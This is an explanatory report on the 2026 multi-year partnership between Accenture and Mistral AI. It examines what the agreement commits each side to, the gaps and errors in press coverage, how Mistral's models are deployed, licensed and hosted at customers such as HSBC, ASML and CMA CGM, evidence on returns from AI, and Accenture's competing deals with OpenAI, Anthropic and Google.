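# The 2026 partnership between Accenture and Mistral AI

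## What Accenture and Mistral AI agreed in February 2026

Accenture and Mistral AI announced a multi-year commercial agreement on 26 February 2026. Accenture is one of the world's largest consulting and technology services companies. Mistral AI is a French developer of large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. In a joint release that Accenture published that day, the companies committed to building and selling AI systems for large organisations together and training clients to run them. Accenture would also buy Mistral's products for its own staff. Both companies presented the agreement as a way to use advanced AI without giving up control of it. This aim is often called sovereign AI, meaning AI that an organisation or country can keep using and controlling without depending on a foreign supplier or government. Sellers define the term in different ways,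 and the release contains no definition.

### The two companies

Accenture is a systems integrator: clients pay it to choose, connect, install and often run other firms' technology. It had about 784,000 employees at the time of the announcement. In the fiscal year ending 31 August 2026, its revenue was $74.2 billion, including $27.0 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to an Accenture fact sheet. Roughly half of the total came from consulting and half from managed services, which are contracts to run a client's systems or business processes. Most of this work involves other companies' technology. Accenture's ten largest technology partners accounted for more than 60% of its revenue that year, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary of Accenture's October 2026 investor call.

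A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Before a bank can use one to check loan files, someone has to connect it to the bank's records, limit what it can access, test it for errors and change how the staff do the job. Accenture sells this work. In the company's *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Julie Sweet likened a model to a powerful engine that still needs wheels and a transmission.

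Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two at Meta. The company was worth around €11.7 billion when it signed with Accenture, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral and Accenture strike deal to help businesses deploy AI*, and €21 billion after a funding round that September. Mistral has a little over 1,000 employees, and Accenture has several hundred times as many. Mistral can send its own engineers to only a limited number of clients, which is probably the most obvious reason for it to want a partner like Accenture.

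Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds, and run them on their own machines, subject to the model's licence. A client can therefore use these models without sending its data to Mistral. A model consists mostly of parameters, so their number largely determines how much memory it needs. Mistral Large 3, the company's largest open-weight model when it signed with Accenture, has 675 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, they fill about 1,350 gigabytes, far more than a single AI chip holds, so a client needs a server with many such chips. The smallest Ministral 3 model has 3 billion parameters, fills about 6 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

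Mistral released both of these under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits free commercial use and modification. Accenture therefore needed no agreement with Mistral to install either of them for a client. The licence does not cover Mistral's proprietary models, its paid software or help from its engineers, so much of what the agreement adds must be access to these.

### The four commitments

The release contains four undertakings. All are short, and none comes with a date or a quantity.

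The first commitment in the release is to develop and deliver AI systems together for problems in particular industries. Mistral will contribute its research and products, and Accenture its experience of designing and governing large installations. Consultancy.eu's *Accenture and Mistral AI join forces for sovereign AI in Europe* (2026) describes this division of labour more plainly, with Mistral providing the software and Accenture designing, implementing and scaling it. The client would pay Accenture for its labour and Mistral for any software that needs a paid licence. Neither company has explained how they would divide the income from a jointly built product, or which of them would own it. A reasonable test of this commitment is a named product that both companies offer and that at least one client uses in its daily work. A pilot would not be enough, because the release refers to large-scale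 deployment. However, the companies could claim success with less, because they describe what they will build as "solutions", which in consulting can mean anything from packaged software to a one-off project.

The commitment to joint selling is based only on the phrase "go-to-market collaboration", which Mauro Macchi, who runs Accenture's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, used in the release. The release doesn't describe how this will work. Accenture might buy licences from Mistral and resell them at a margin, or the client might sign a separate contract with each company, with or without a referral fee for Accenture. Either way, a signed client that bought Mistral's technology and Accenture's services together would be evidence that the companies had fulfilled the commitment.

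This may be the most valuable part of the agreement for Mistral, because Accenture has long-standing client relationships that a three-year-old company cannot have. Sweet told investors in June that 195 of Accenture's 200 largest clients had been clients for more than ten years (Accenture, *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2026). But nothing in the release obliges Accenture to recommend Mistral to any of them, and Accenture also has agreements with the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

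The companies also promised training and certification programmes to teach clients' staff to deploy, fine-tune (train further on an organisation's own examples) and operate systems built on Mistral's technology. They also promised support for change management, which means helping people adopt new ways of working. The release lists no prices, but clients would presumably pay, since Accenture already runs an education business, LearnVantage. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than the others, because they can look at a course's syllabus and count the people certified.

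Training also affects whether clients get the control they are promised. A client whose own engineers can run and retrain a model depends less on either company. One that has downloaded an open-weight model but needs Accenture to operate it has replaced one dependence with another, though perhaps a milder one, since it could hire a different integrator. Accenture can charge for the training, but it could also lose business as a result, since half of its revenue comes from running things for clients.

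Finally, Accenture will become a paying customer of Mistral. It will equip its professionals with Mistral's models and products, including Mistral AI Studio, and build the technology into its own operations to support its work for clients. Mistral AI Studio is a product for building, testing and running applications and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as databases or software. This is the only commitment in which the release makes clear that one partner pays the other. A few hundred subscriptions would satisfy the wording, so better evidence of adoption would be a count of regular users, or an internal task for which Accenture chose a Mistral model over a competitor's. Consultants who have built agents in Studio for Accenture are also better able to sell and install it elsewhere.

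The two executives described their aims but gave no further terms of the agreement. Macchi said clients wanted high performance together with the "complete ownership" that Mistral's technology offers, and called Mistral's models "sovereign". Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spoke of performance, control and customisation, and of helping industries get a return on their AI spending. Taken literally, "complete ownership" is too strong. A client that downloads an open-weight model has a copy and a licence to use it, but Mistral keeps the rights to the model. A client's rights to use Mistral's proprietary models depend on its contract.

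### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company stated what the agreement is worth, and they described its length only as "multi-year". They did not say how many Accenture employees will use Mistral's products, name any clients, or mention whether either side had accepted limits on working with competitors. Accenture, at least, had not ruled out working with other developers. Consultancy.eu noted that OpenAI had chosen it as one of four global partners just days before the announcement. The release also gives no details of where Mistral's models will run or where clients' data will be stored.

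These gaps are common in announcements of this kind and do not show that the agreement is small, but they prevent outsiders from working out how much either company has at stake. The agreement could commit Accenture to a minimum purchase, for example, or it could simply state that the two companies intend to look for business together.

The release ends with a legal notice in which Accenture warned that the partnership "might not achieve its anticipated benefits". Companies with shares listed in the United States attach such notices to their forecasts because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives them some protection from shareholder lawsuits if they do. The warning is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Accenture had doubts. The notice lists "will" among the words that may mark a statement as a forecast, and the companies used "will" in all their main undertakings.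 Accenture added that such statements are not promises and that it accepts no duty to update them, so it has not committed to telling the public whether the training programmes opened or how many of its people use Studio.

### Two errors in the coverage

Some of the reporting filled these gaps with claims that the release does not support. Elets Technomedia's *Accenture and Mistral AI Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Scale Enterprise AI Globally* (2026), published a day after the announcement, states that Accenture will equip "its 784,000 professionals" with Mistral's models and products. That figure comes from the standard description of Accenture at the end of the release, where it counts all employees. The release's sentence about equipping staff refers to "its professionals" without a number. Verdict kept to that wording and reported only that the workforce would have access to Mistral's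 tools. Accenture is also unlikely to equip all 784,000 employees, since Studio is a tool for building AI applications, which most employees of a company that size do not do.

The other error is Consultancy.eu's report that organisations' data "remains hosted on servers within the EU". This comes straight after a paraphrase of Macchi, so a reader would take it for a term of the partnership. In the release, the companies offered only deployments "aligned with regional requirements", and they addressed the offer to organisations around the world as well as in Europe. A European client can keep its data in the EU by running an open-weight model on its own machines there, but it can also run the same model on an American company's cloud or in a data centre on another continent. The location depends on what each client buys and how Accenture sets it up, so a client that needs its data to stay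 in the EU would have to write that into its contract.

### The record from March to December 2026

Accenture's quarterly calls with investors are the best public source on what followed, though they contain little information. The first call after the announcement took place three weeks later, on 19 March. Sweet said that bookings from what she called key emerging AI and data partners were on track to more than double in fiscal 2026. Bookings are the value of signed contracts, most of which turns into revenue later. Sweet did not name Mistral during the call. Kevin McVeigh, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how large this newer business was compared with Accenture's older partnerships, and Sweet replied that both were growing strongly, without giving a figure. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and the American data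 analysis company Palantir as examples of the emerging partners.

Mistral came up once in the call of 18 June, when Sweet repeated the forecast and this time listed the partners: Anthropic, Databricks, Gemini, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and Snowflake. The list is alphabetical, so the order does not indicate their relative importance. Sweet also named several organisations that had recently announced large AI programmes with Accenture, including BT, Stellantis and Vodafone, but did not connect any of them with Mistral.

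Mistral's technology could be in use at an Accenture client without either company having mentioned it, because Accenture often describes a project without saying whose model it uses. In the same call, Sweet credited work for the American broadband company Cox Communications to Accenture and "a leading large language model provider", without naming the provider.

By the 1 October call, results had comfortably exceeded the forecast. AlphaSense reported that bookings with the eight emerging partners had more than tripled over the fiscal year and revenue had more than doubled. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO*, from the same call, that more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with Accenture during the year. Accenture also told investors that private and sovereign AI were becoming more important to clients, and that it now offered services for open-weight models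 throughout their life cycle. Both developments suit Mistral, but neither is specific to it, because several other developers also publish open-weight models.

The combined figure does not show how Mistral did, because the eight partners' total bookings could have tripled from fiscal 2025 without any growth in the bookings linked to Mistral. The agreement was also only about six months old when the fiscal year ended in August, which is little time for a large organisation to choose a supplier and sign. Sweet had said in June that clients in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were taking longer over decisions, and Europe is where Mistral should appeal most.

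As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have publicly named a joint client or a jointly developed product, opened a certification programme, or said how many Accenture employees use Mistral's tools. Client confidentiality could explain the missing names, and slow sales could explain the missing products. Neither explains the apparent lack of a certification programme as well, because the companies could have launched one without any client agreeing to publicity.

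Accenture's reporting is unlikely to show how much revenue Mistral contributes any time soon. From fiscal 2027, the company will combine its emerging partners, its ten largest partners and the computer maker Dell into a single group and report on that group once a year. Mistral's contribution will then be part of a total that covers well over half of Accenture's revenue.

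## How Mistral's models are put to work at HSBC, ASML and CMA CGM

Accenture and Mistral have not named a joint client, so Mistral's existing customers are the best guide to what the two companies are selling. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral's announcement of its September 2026 funding round, reports that Mistral works with more than 125 large companies and highlights the bank HSBC, the chip equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM. All three signed directly with Mistral before Accenture did, and their announcements mention no integrator.

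### The three customers

HSBC, a London-based bank with about 210,000 employees, signed a multi-year agreement with Mistral in December 2025. The bank gets Mistral's commercial models, including future ones, and its staff develop applications with Mistral's engineers and scientists. The tasks HSBC listed are mostly office work: analysing the long documents behind a loan, translating, drafting messages to clients and looking for savings in procurement. Employees would use the models through the bank's existing AI platform. Fraud checks and customer onboarding might follow. The models run on HSBC's own systems, so loan files do not have to leave the bank.

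HSBC did not say which models it uses, how many employees use them or what they have achieved. Mistral's customer page, *HSBC and Mistral* (2026), contains only a quotation from HSBC's chief executive, repeated from the December announcement. The chief executive has also said that 85% of employees have generative AI tools, as Business Chief's *HSBC* reported, but that figure covers tools from every supplier. HSBC expects a later agreement with Google to bring more than 200 new uses of AI within two years and gains of over $100 million, according to The Business Times' *HSBC, Google AI partnership set to add over US$100 million gains* (2026). It does not appear to have published any forecast for its work with Mistral.

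ASML is a Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. When one of these machines fails, engineers search error logs and service records for the cause. A single machine can produce terabytes of data. ASML has tested Mistral's technology on this search. ASML (2026) reported that in early pilots the technology identified certain errors more than 70% faster while matching the engineers' accuracy. A ten-hour diagnosis would take under three hours if this means 70% less time, or under six if it means 1.7 times the speed.

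This is the only measured result that any of the three customers has published for its work with Mistral, and ASML measured it itself. ASML did not say how many faults the pilots covered or how it judged accuracy, and the "certain" errors may be the ones the system handles best. ASML also has a financial interest in Mistral's reputation. It says it invested €1.3 billion in the company and came to hold about 11% of it. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it does not show how much time ASML would save across all its repairs.

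ASML also uses Mistral for agents that look for software faults and tools that write technical documentation, according to Mistral AI's *ASML accelerates advanced semiconductor lithography with Mistral* (2026). The two companies are also working on a tool for optical proximity correction, in which engineers alter a chip's pattern before printing to compensate for distortions. ASML completed an early validation of the tool with a customer in January 2026. It has not disclosed which models it uses, where they run or how many users they have.

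CMA CGM, a French shipping and logistics group, has the largest announced rollout of the three. In April 2025 it signed a five-year contract with Mistral, which Sifted valued at €100 million. That averages €20 million a year, compared with the €30 million that Mistral's annual recurring revenue had reached in 2024. CMA CGM was already a shareholder because it had invested in Mistral's first funding round in 2023.

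The main product so far is "MAIA, Powered by Mistral", a platform on which CMA CGM builds agents and connects them to its internal applications. The rollout began on 1 June 2026 and is meant to reach nearly 80,000 employees in shipping, logistics and media, according to CMA CGM's *AI Now Summit*. The company has not said how many use it. Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) describes tasks such as helping to release cargo, processing shipping documents, answering clients' requests and checking facts for journalists. CMA CGM receives more than 54 million customer requests a year, so even a small saving on each could add up, but it has not published any results. It has also not said which Mistral models MAIA uses or where they run. Its staff also use Microsoft's Copilot.

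About twenty Mistral engineers have joined CMA CGM's teams in Marseille and at its media headquarters, up from six at the start of the contract. Sending twenty engineers to each of Mistral's 125 large customers would take 2,500 people, more than twice its staff. Most customers surely need fewer, but Mistral would still run short of engineers without partners such as Accenture.

### A better documented case at Capgemini

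Capgemini, a French systems integrator with about 350,000 employees and a competitor of Accenture, provides more detail than HSBC, ASML or CMA CGM. Its programmers needed an AI coding assistant for work with defence, aerospace and public sector clients, many of which do not allow their code on an outside cloud. Capgemini ran an assistant on its own machines, at first using another company's open model. Only 30% of programmers adopted that version, and about half of its suggestions were right.

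Capgemini then replaced that model with Codestral, Mistral's coding model, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 90%, adoption reached 100%, and all of the roughly 50 client projects reported higher productivity, according to Mistral AI's *Capgemini transforms software engineering with a self-hosted AI assistant powered by Mistral*. The gains extended to older languages such as Ada, which matter to clients whose software dates from the 1980s.

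The figures come from Capgemini, and Mistral published them as marketing. Neither company defined accuracy or adoption, or said how much time the projects saved. Capgemini also coached its developers and changed how it introduced the tool, so the rise in adoption cannot be attributed to the new model alone. The case still shows that an integrator has to persuade people to use a model as well as install it, because most of Capgemini's developers ignored a working assistant that the company installed in 2023.

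### The steps of a deployment

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that reads applications for business loans and lists what is missing. The bank has to choose the task, the model and where to run it, usually with an integrator's advice. The integrator then usually connects the model to the bank's systems, tests it and builds the agents. It may also monitor the finished system under a managed services contract. Fine-tuning needs rarer skills, so the integrator might leave it to the model's developer. Mistral also offers to do all of this itself, with its own strategists, engineers and scientists.

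The work begins with choosing a measure of success, which the bank needs to compare models sensibly. For the loan assistant, this could be the share of missing documents it finds and the time an employee saves on each application. A small model costs less and answers faster, and it may be good enough for sorting documents, but a larger one will probably do better on a complicated set of accounts. The bank should try several models on its own files, since scores on public tests may not carry over to loan applications.

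The next choice is where the model will run. Mistral AI's *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier* sets out four options:

- Mistral runs the model on its own infrastructure in the EU, and the client's software sends requests over the internet.
- Mistral reserves computing capacity for one client and manages it.
- The client runs Mistral's software in its own account with a cloud provider.
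- The client runs the software on its own machines, in a data centre or close to where it needs the answers, such as a factory.

The first option requires the least work, and the client pays by use. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a price of $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. A 100-page loan file might contain 70,000 tokens, so reading it once would cost about five cents. At that price, a client with little work for the model would struggle to justify its own servers on cost alone. HSBC and Capgemini host models themselves mainly to keep data inside their own systems.

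Self-hosting also moves responsibility to the client. Under Mistral AI's (2026) terms for products on customers' machines, the client alone is responsible for configuring the machines, and Mistral accepts no liability for interruptions or lost data. If a partner installs the products, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* direct the client's requests to that partner rather than to Mistral. Integrators can therefore sell support as a service, and the quality of the client's support will depend heavily on the integrator.

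The model then needs access to the bank's documents, because it has never seen them. The usual method is retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's parameters do not change, so the bank can update a policy by replacing a document. The integrator must also carry over the bank's access rules, or an employee could use the assistant to learn about a client whose file they are not allowed to open.

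Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. For the loan assistant, the training examples would be past applications with the correct lists of missing documents. The method is useful for a specialised format or vocabulary, but less so for facts that change, because each change would require more training. It can also take far more hardware than running the model. *Mistral Medium 3.5*, a guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a fine-tuning run that the company tested on 64 processors, but adds that smaller runs fit on one or two servers. Many clients will get good enough results from retrieval and careful instructions. For the rest, Mistral sells Forge, a product for training custom models.

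Before anyone relies on the assistant, the integrator tests it on past applications for which the bank knows the right answer. ASML's comparison with its engineers was a test of this kind. The average score is not enough, because a missed guarantee on a large loan costs the bank more than a misspelt name. The bank's own loan officers have to decide which errors are acceptable, since an integrator rarely knows the business well enough. Testers should also try documents that contain hidden instructions to the model, because an applicant could use these to manipulate the result.

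If the bank wants the assistant to request the missing documents and update the file as well as answer questions, someone has to build an agent in Mistral's Studio. The builder writes the agent's instructions, connects it to the email system and the loan database, and decides which actions need an employee's approval. According to Mistral AI, Studio has kept a record of each version of these instructions and its owner since July 2026. If the agent starts asking for the wrong form, the bank can check whether somebody changed its instructions.

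For as long as the system runs, the operator monitors errors, costs and complaints, and repeats the tests whenever the bank's documents or the model change. Models change often. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, eleven months after its release, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) names Large 4 as the replacement. A client with its own copy of Large 3 can keep using it, but one that relies on Mistral's cloud should plan to move to a new model and test everything again. This repeated testing is steady work for an integrator, and clients should budget for it from the start.

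### How much hardware a model needs

A client that wants to host a model itself has to know how much memory the model takes up. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, has published parameters and is small enough for one server. It has 128 billion parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they take up 256 gigabytes. Rounding them to 8 bits, a technique called quantisation, halves this, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again. The rounding can make answers slightly worse, so the client should run its tests on the rounded version.

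The table shows the memory needed for the parameters alone and the smallest number of 80-gigabyte AI processors that could hold them. It includes Mistral Large 4, the company's largest model, with about 1 trillion parameters.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5 | 256 GB, 4 processors | 128 GB, 2 processors | 64 GB, 1 processor |
| Large 4 | 2,000 GB, 25 processors | 1,000 GB, 13 processors | 500 GB, 7 processors |

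A real installation needs more than this. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to calculate them again. Medium 3.5 has 88 layers, and by the architecture that NVIDIA describes, each layer stores two sets of eight lists of 128 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, the total is:

88 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 360,448 bytes per token

This is about 0.36 megabytes per token. A contract of 10,000 tokens therefore needs 3.6 gigabytes, and a text of 256,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, needs about 92 gigabytes. With the 4-bit version on a single 80-gigabyte processor, at most 16 gigabytes remain, enough for about 44,000 tokens shared among everyone using the model at that moment. One processor might be enough for a small team with short documents, but not for a department of loan officers. Mistral's example for running the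 model uses eight processors.

Medium 3.5 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while Large 4 is a mixture of experts. Many of Large 4's layers contain a large number of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 52 billion of its parameters at a time, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the figure as 49 billion at the preview three weeks earlier.

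A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Large 4 therefore needs about 104 billion operations per token, compared with 2,000 billion if it used all its parameters and 256 billion for Medium 3.5. But it needs about eight times as much storage as Medium 3.5, because the router may send the next token to different experts. All the experts have to be in fast memory, since fetching them from a disk each time would make the model extremely slow.

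Stanciuc reported that Mistral offers a quantised version of Large 4 that runs on four B200 or B300 processors. Four B200s have about 768 gigabytes of memory in total, so the parameters must take up well under 8 bits each on average. Any large company that can buy or rent one powerful server can therefore run Mistral's best model, though serving thousands of employees at once would take several servers.

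### What the licences allow

Companies can download Mistral's Medium 3.5, but its licence may not allow all of them to use it. Mistral released the model under what it calls a Modified MIT License. The ordinary MIT licence is one of the most permissive in software, but Mistral's version has "exceptions for companies with large revenue". The Decoder noted that Mistral had previously used the Apache 2.0 licence.

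The exceptions are broad. Mistral had used a licence of the same name for Devstral 2, a coding model that Medium 3.5 has since replaced. That licence, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. Such a company can use the model on Mistral's cloud or ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral can grant or refuse "at its sole discretion". NVIDIA gives the limit for Medium 3.5 as $20 million a year. The difference matters to a medium-sized business, but not to the companies in this section. Accenture's revenue averages about $6.2 billion a month, roughly 300 times the higher limit.

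A large company therefore needs an agreement with Mistral to run Medium 3.5 on its own machines, even for non-commercial use. Hiring an integrator does not remove this requirement. The restriction in the Devstral text also covers modified versions and copies from third parties, so if Accenture fine-tuned such a model for a bank, the bank would still need Mistral's permission to use it. NVIDIA (2026) likewise refers companies to Mistral if they want to deploy NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Medium 3.5.

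Large 4's licence terms are less clear. Before the release, Franzen reported that Mistral would publish the model under its own custom licence. Such a licence can contain any conditions, including a revenue limit, so a large company may not be able to use Large 4 for free even though the parameters are online. Anyone who needs certainty can choose one of the models that Mistral still releases under Apache 2.0, which has no revenue limit. These include Small 4, which Mistral AI announced in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026).

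These terms further weaken the promise of "complete ownership" that Macchi made for Accenture. A client with an Apache-licensed model comes fairly close to complete ownership, but a large client with Medium 3.5 has only the rights its contract gives it. Mistral's standard terms for products on a client's own machines are typical of rented software. The client must send quarterly reports if the contract limits its usage, and Mistral may inspect its records, premises and computers once a year. Mistral can also demand the destruction of any unauthorised copies it finds.

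Clauses like these are common in business software, and big companies often negotiate better ones, but they are hard to reconcile with Mistral's marketing. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* promises customers the power to "own, customize, and control their AI", and the company told investors in September that its customers are never tied to a single supplier's prices. Yet a bank that builds its loan system on Medium 3.5 depends on Mistral's prices when its contract comes up for renewal. Switching to another model would mean repeating much of the testing and any fine-tuning.

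### Whether companies earn a return

Mensch promoted the Accenture agreement partly as a way for companies to get a return on their AI spending. None of the customers above has published how much profit it has made from using Mistral's models, so the evidence has to come from wider studies. Those studies give some support to the idea that AI can pay off, but much less to the idea that an outside partner makes this more likely.

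McKinsey, a consulting company that competes with Accenture and sells advice on AI, surveys businesses about AI every year. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the 39% a year earlier. The 2025 survey had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, and most of those who saw an effect put it at less than 5% of operating profit. These are respondents' own estimates, and few companies can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes their profits in a year. People who answer McKinsey's surveys are also probably more interested in AI than the average manager. The other 63% of companies may still have benefited, because a tool can save one department a lot of time without visibly affecting the profits of a company with 200,000 employees.

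*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) is much gloomier. It concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The paper came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents, and drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects.

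The 95% figure is easy to misread because it includes many organisations that never tried an AI tool built for a specific business task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had considered such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which is not unusual for a new technology. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers relied on what people told them rather than on company accounts. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, since the report recommends the kind of agents the project wants adopted.

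The same report's most important finding for Accenture is that projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for projects that companies built themselves. Companies may bring in partners for simpler tasks, or mainly when they have a large budget and the backing of senior management. Either would raise the success rate, so the data cannot prove that outside help doubles the chance of success, though sellers of AI services can quote the figures that way. Challapally and colleagues warned that the figures were self-reported and might not account for such differences. "Partner" in their report also mostly means the supplier of a tool that adapts to the client, which describes Mistral better than Accenture. Finally, a company can deploy a system, use it every day and still lose money on it.

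Another finding was that where companies did save money, much of the saving came from spending less on outsourced business processes and outside agencies. Accenture sells this kind of outsourcing, so a successful project with Mistral's models could reduce what the same client pays Accenture for other work.

Stronger studies cover far more companies. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Pal and colleagues, 2026) combined survey answers with financial accounts for more than 12,000 companies in the EU and the United States. Well-run companies may adopt AI sooner, which would distort a simple comparison of companies with and without it. The researchers therefore predicted each European company's use of AI from the adoption rate among similar American companies, which should not depend on how well the European company is run. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity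 (output per worker) by 4% on average. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large companies, and investment in software, data and staff training increased them.

This study is the best available support for what Accenture and Mistral are selling, particularly the training. But its method fails if something else, such as a boom in demand, drives American adoption and also raises productivity in the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic. The study also covers many kinds of AI, including systems older than today's language models. Higher output per worker does not guarantee a profit after a company pays for the software, servers and consultants.

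*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. This does not necessarily contradict the 4% estimate, because executives could easily miss a gain of that size. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

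Neither of the two larger studies compares companies that hired an integrator with those that did not, so the case for paying one depends on weaker evidence, such as the NANDA comparison and Capgemini's account of its own developers. A client can protect itself by timing the task before the project starts and tying part of the integrator's fee to the improvement. For the loan assistant, this would mean timing a few hundred applications without it and a few hundred with it, then subtracting the system's full cost from the value of the time saved.

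## Accenture's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Accenture's clients do not have to use Mistral's models. Accenture signed similar agreements with two larger American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, less than three months before the Mistral announcement, and has signed others since. Most of these agreements contain firmer commitments than the Mistral one, so they are a good guide to how often Accenture's consultants are likely to recommend Mistral when other models could do the job.

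### The two agreements of December 2025

Accenture and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced their agreement on 1 December 2025. Accenture agreed to give tens of thousands of its professionals ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, to use in client work. OpenAI said Accenture would have more people trained through OpenAI Certifications, its qualification scheme, than any other company, but did not give a number.

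The two companies also launched a programme for clients. OpenAI provides installation guides, industry examples and security advice, which Accenture applies to departments such as customer service, finance and human resources. Accenture's consultants can build agents for these departments with OpenAI's AgentKit, a product similar to Mistral AI Studio. The announcement mentions Walmart, Morgan Stanley and other companies as existing OpenAI customers, not as joint clients.

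OpenAI described itself as "one of Accenture's primary AI partners". TechInformed noted that the agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed eight days later.

Accenture set up a dedicated unit for Anthropic, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own teams and sales plans. Accenture sets up such groups only for its most important technology partners, according to Anthropic (2025). About 30,000 Accenture professionals, roughly 4% of the workforce, were to receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of developers at the company would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, making Accenture the tool's largest customer by number of users.

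Accenture and Anthropic announced their first joint product on the same day. It helps chief information officers introduce Claude Code across their engineering departments and includes a method for measuring whether programmers become more productive. Accenture and Mistral have not yet named a joint product.

Anthropic and Accenture also planned products for banks, insurers, healthcare, life sciences and the public sector. Organisations in these fields face strict rules on data and security, so they are the most likely to want a model they can run themselves. These are the clients Mistral should suit best, but it has to compete for them inside Accenture with Anthropic, which started earlier and has many more trained staff.

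Accenture confirmed to Szkutak that its agreement with Anthropic runs for three years but declined to discuss the financial terms (*Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, 2025).

### The Frontier Alliance and the Google Cloud group

On 23 February 2026, three days before the Mistral announcement, OpenAI announced its Frontier Alliance with four consulting firms: McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini. Fortune reported that the firms would promote Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Clients could build agents on Frontier or in Mistral's Studio, so Accenture had taken on two partly competing products within a week.

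Capgemini similarly joined OpenAI's alliance, although its programmers use Mistral's Codestral for defence and aerospace projects. Membership evidently does not stop an integrator from choosing another developer's model when a client's code has to stay on the client's machines.

In September 2026 Accenture added a Google Cloud group with up to 1,000 engineers. Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells access to Google's Gemini models.

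The table shows the figures that the companies attached to each agreement. It includes Accenture's second agreement with Anthropic, on safety evaluations.

| Agreement | Figures announced |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise for "tens of thousands" of staff |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | About 30,000 staff trained, Claude Code for "tens of thousands" of developers, three years |
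| Mistral, February 2026 | None |
| Google Cloud, September 2026 | Up to 1,000 engineers |
| Anthropic evaluations, September 2026 | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years |

Most of these figures are loose. "Up to 1,000" sets a maximum but no minimum, and someone trained on Claude may never use it for a client. None of the figures for the commercial agreements is a sales target. Still, an outsider could ask Accenture next year whether it has trained 30,000 people on Claude, but could not ask an equivalent question about Mistral.

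The number of consultants trained to use each company's models probably affects which models Accenture sells. Suppose an insurer wants a claims-handling system, and Accenture needs twelve people who can start next month. If thousands of consultants know Claude and only a few hundred know Mistral's products, Accenture will find a Claude team sooner, and that team will have more past projects to show the insurer. Mistral could lose the work for these reasons without anyone having compared the models.

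### Why Accenture signs with competitors

Accenture earns most of its money from labour, and it can charge for connecting a model to a bank's records whichever company developed the model. With an exclusive agreement, it would lose every client that preferred another supplier. Relying on one developer would also be risky, because the lead changes quickly. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its share of the enterprise market had grown from 24% to 40%. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but even a smaller shift would be a good reason for an integrator to work with several developers.

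The developers want several partners for a similar reason. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) argued that installing AI is harder than its sellers suggest, and that both developers would need integrators to reach more customers. It added that the big cloud companies, some of which have their own models, already have large networks of integrators.

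Anthropic has since built a partner network too. The consulting firm Bain, which had already given Claude to its 19,000 employees, joined the top tier in August 2026. That tier requires 1,000 certified practitioners, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). Accenture's training target is thirty times that number, so it is still an unusually large partner, but Anthropic would still have other partners without it.

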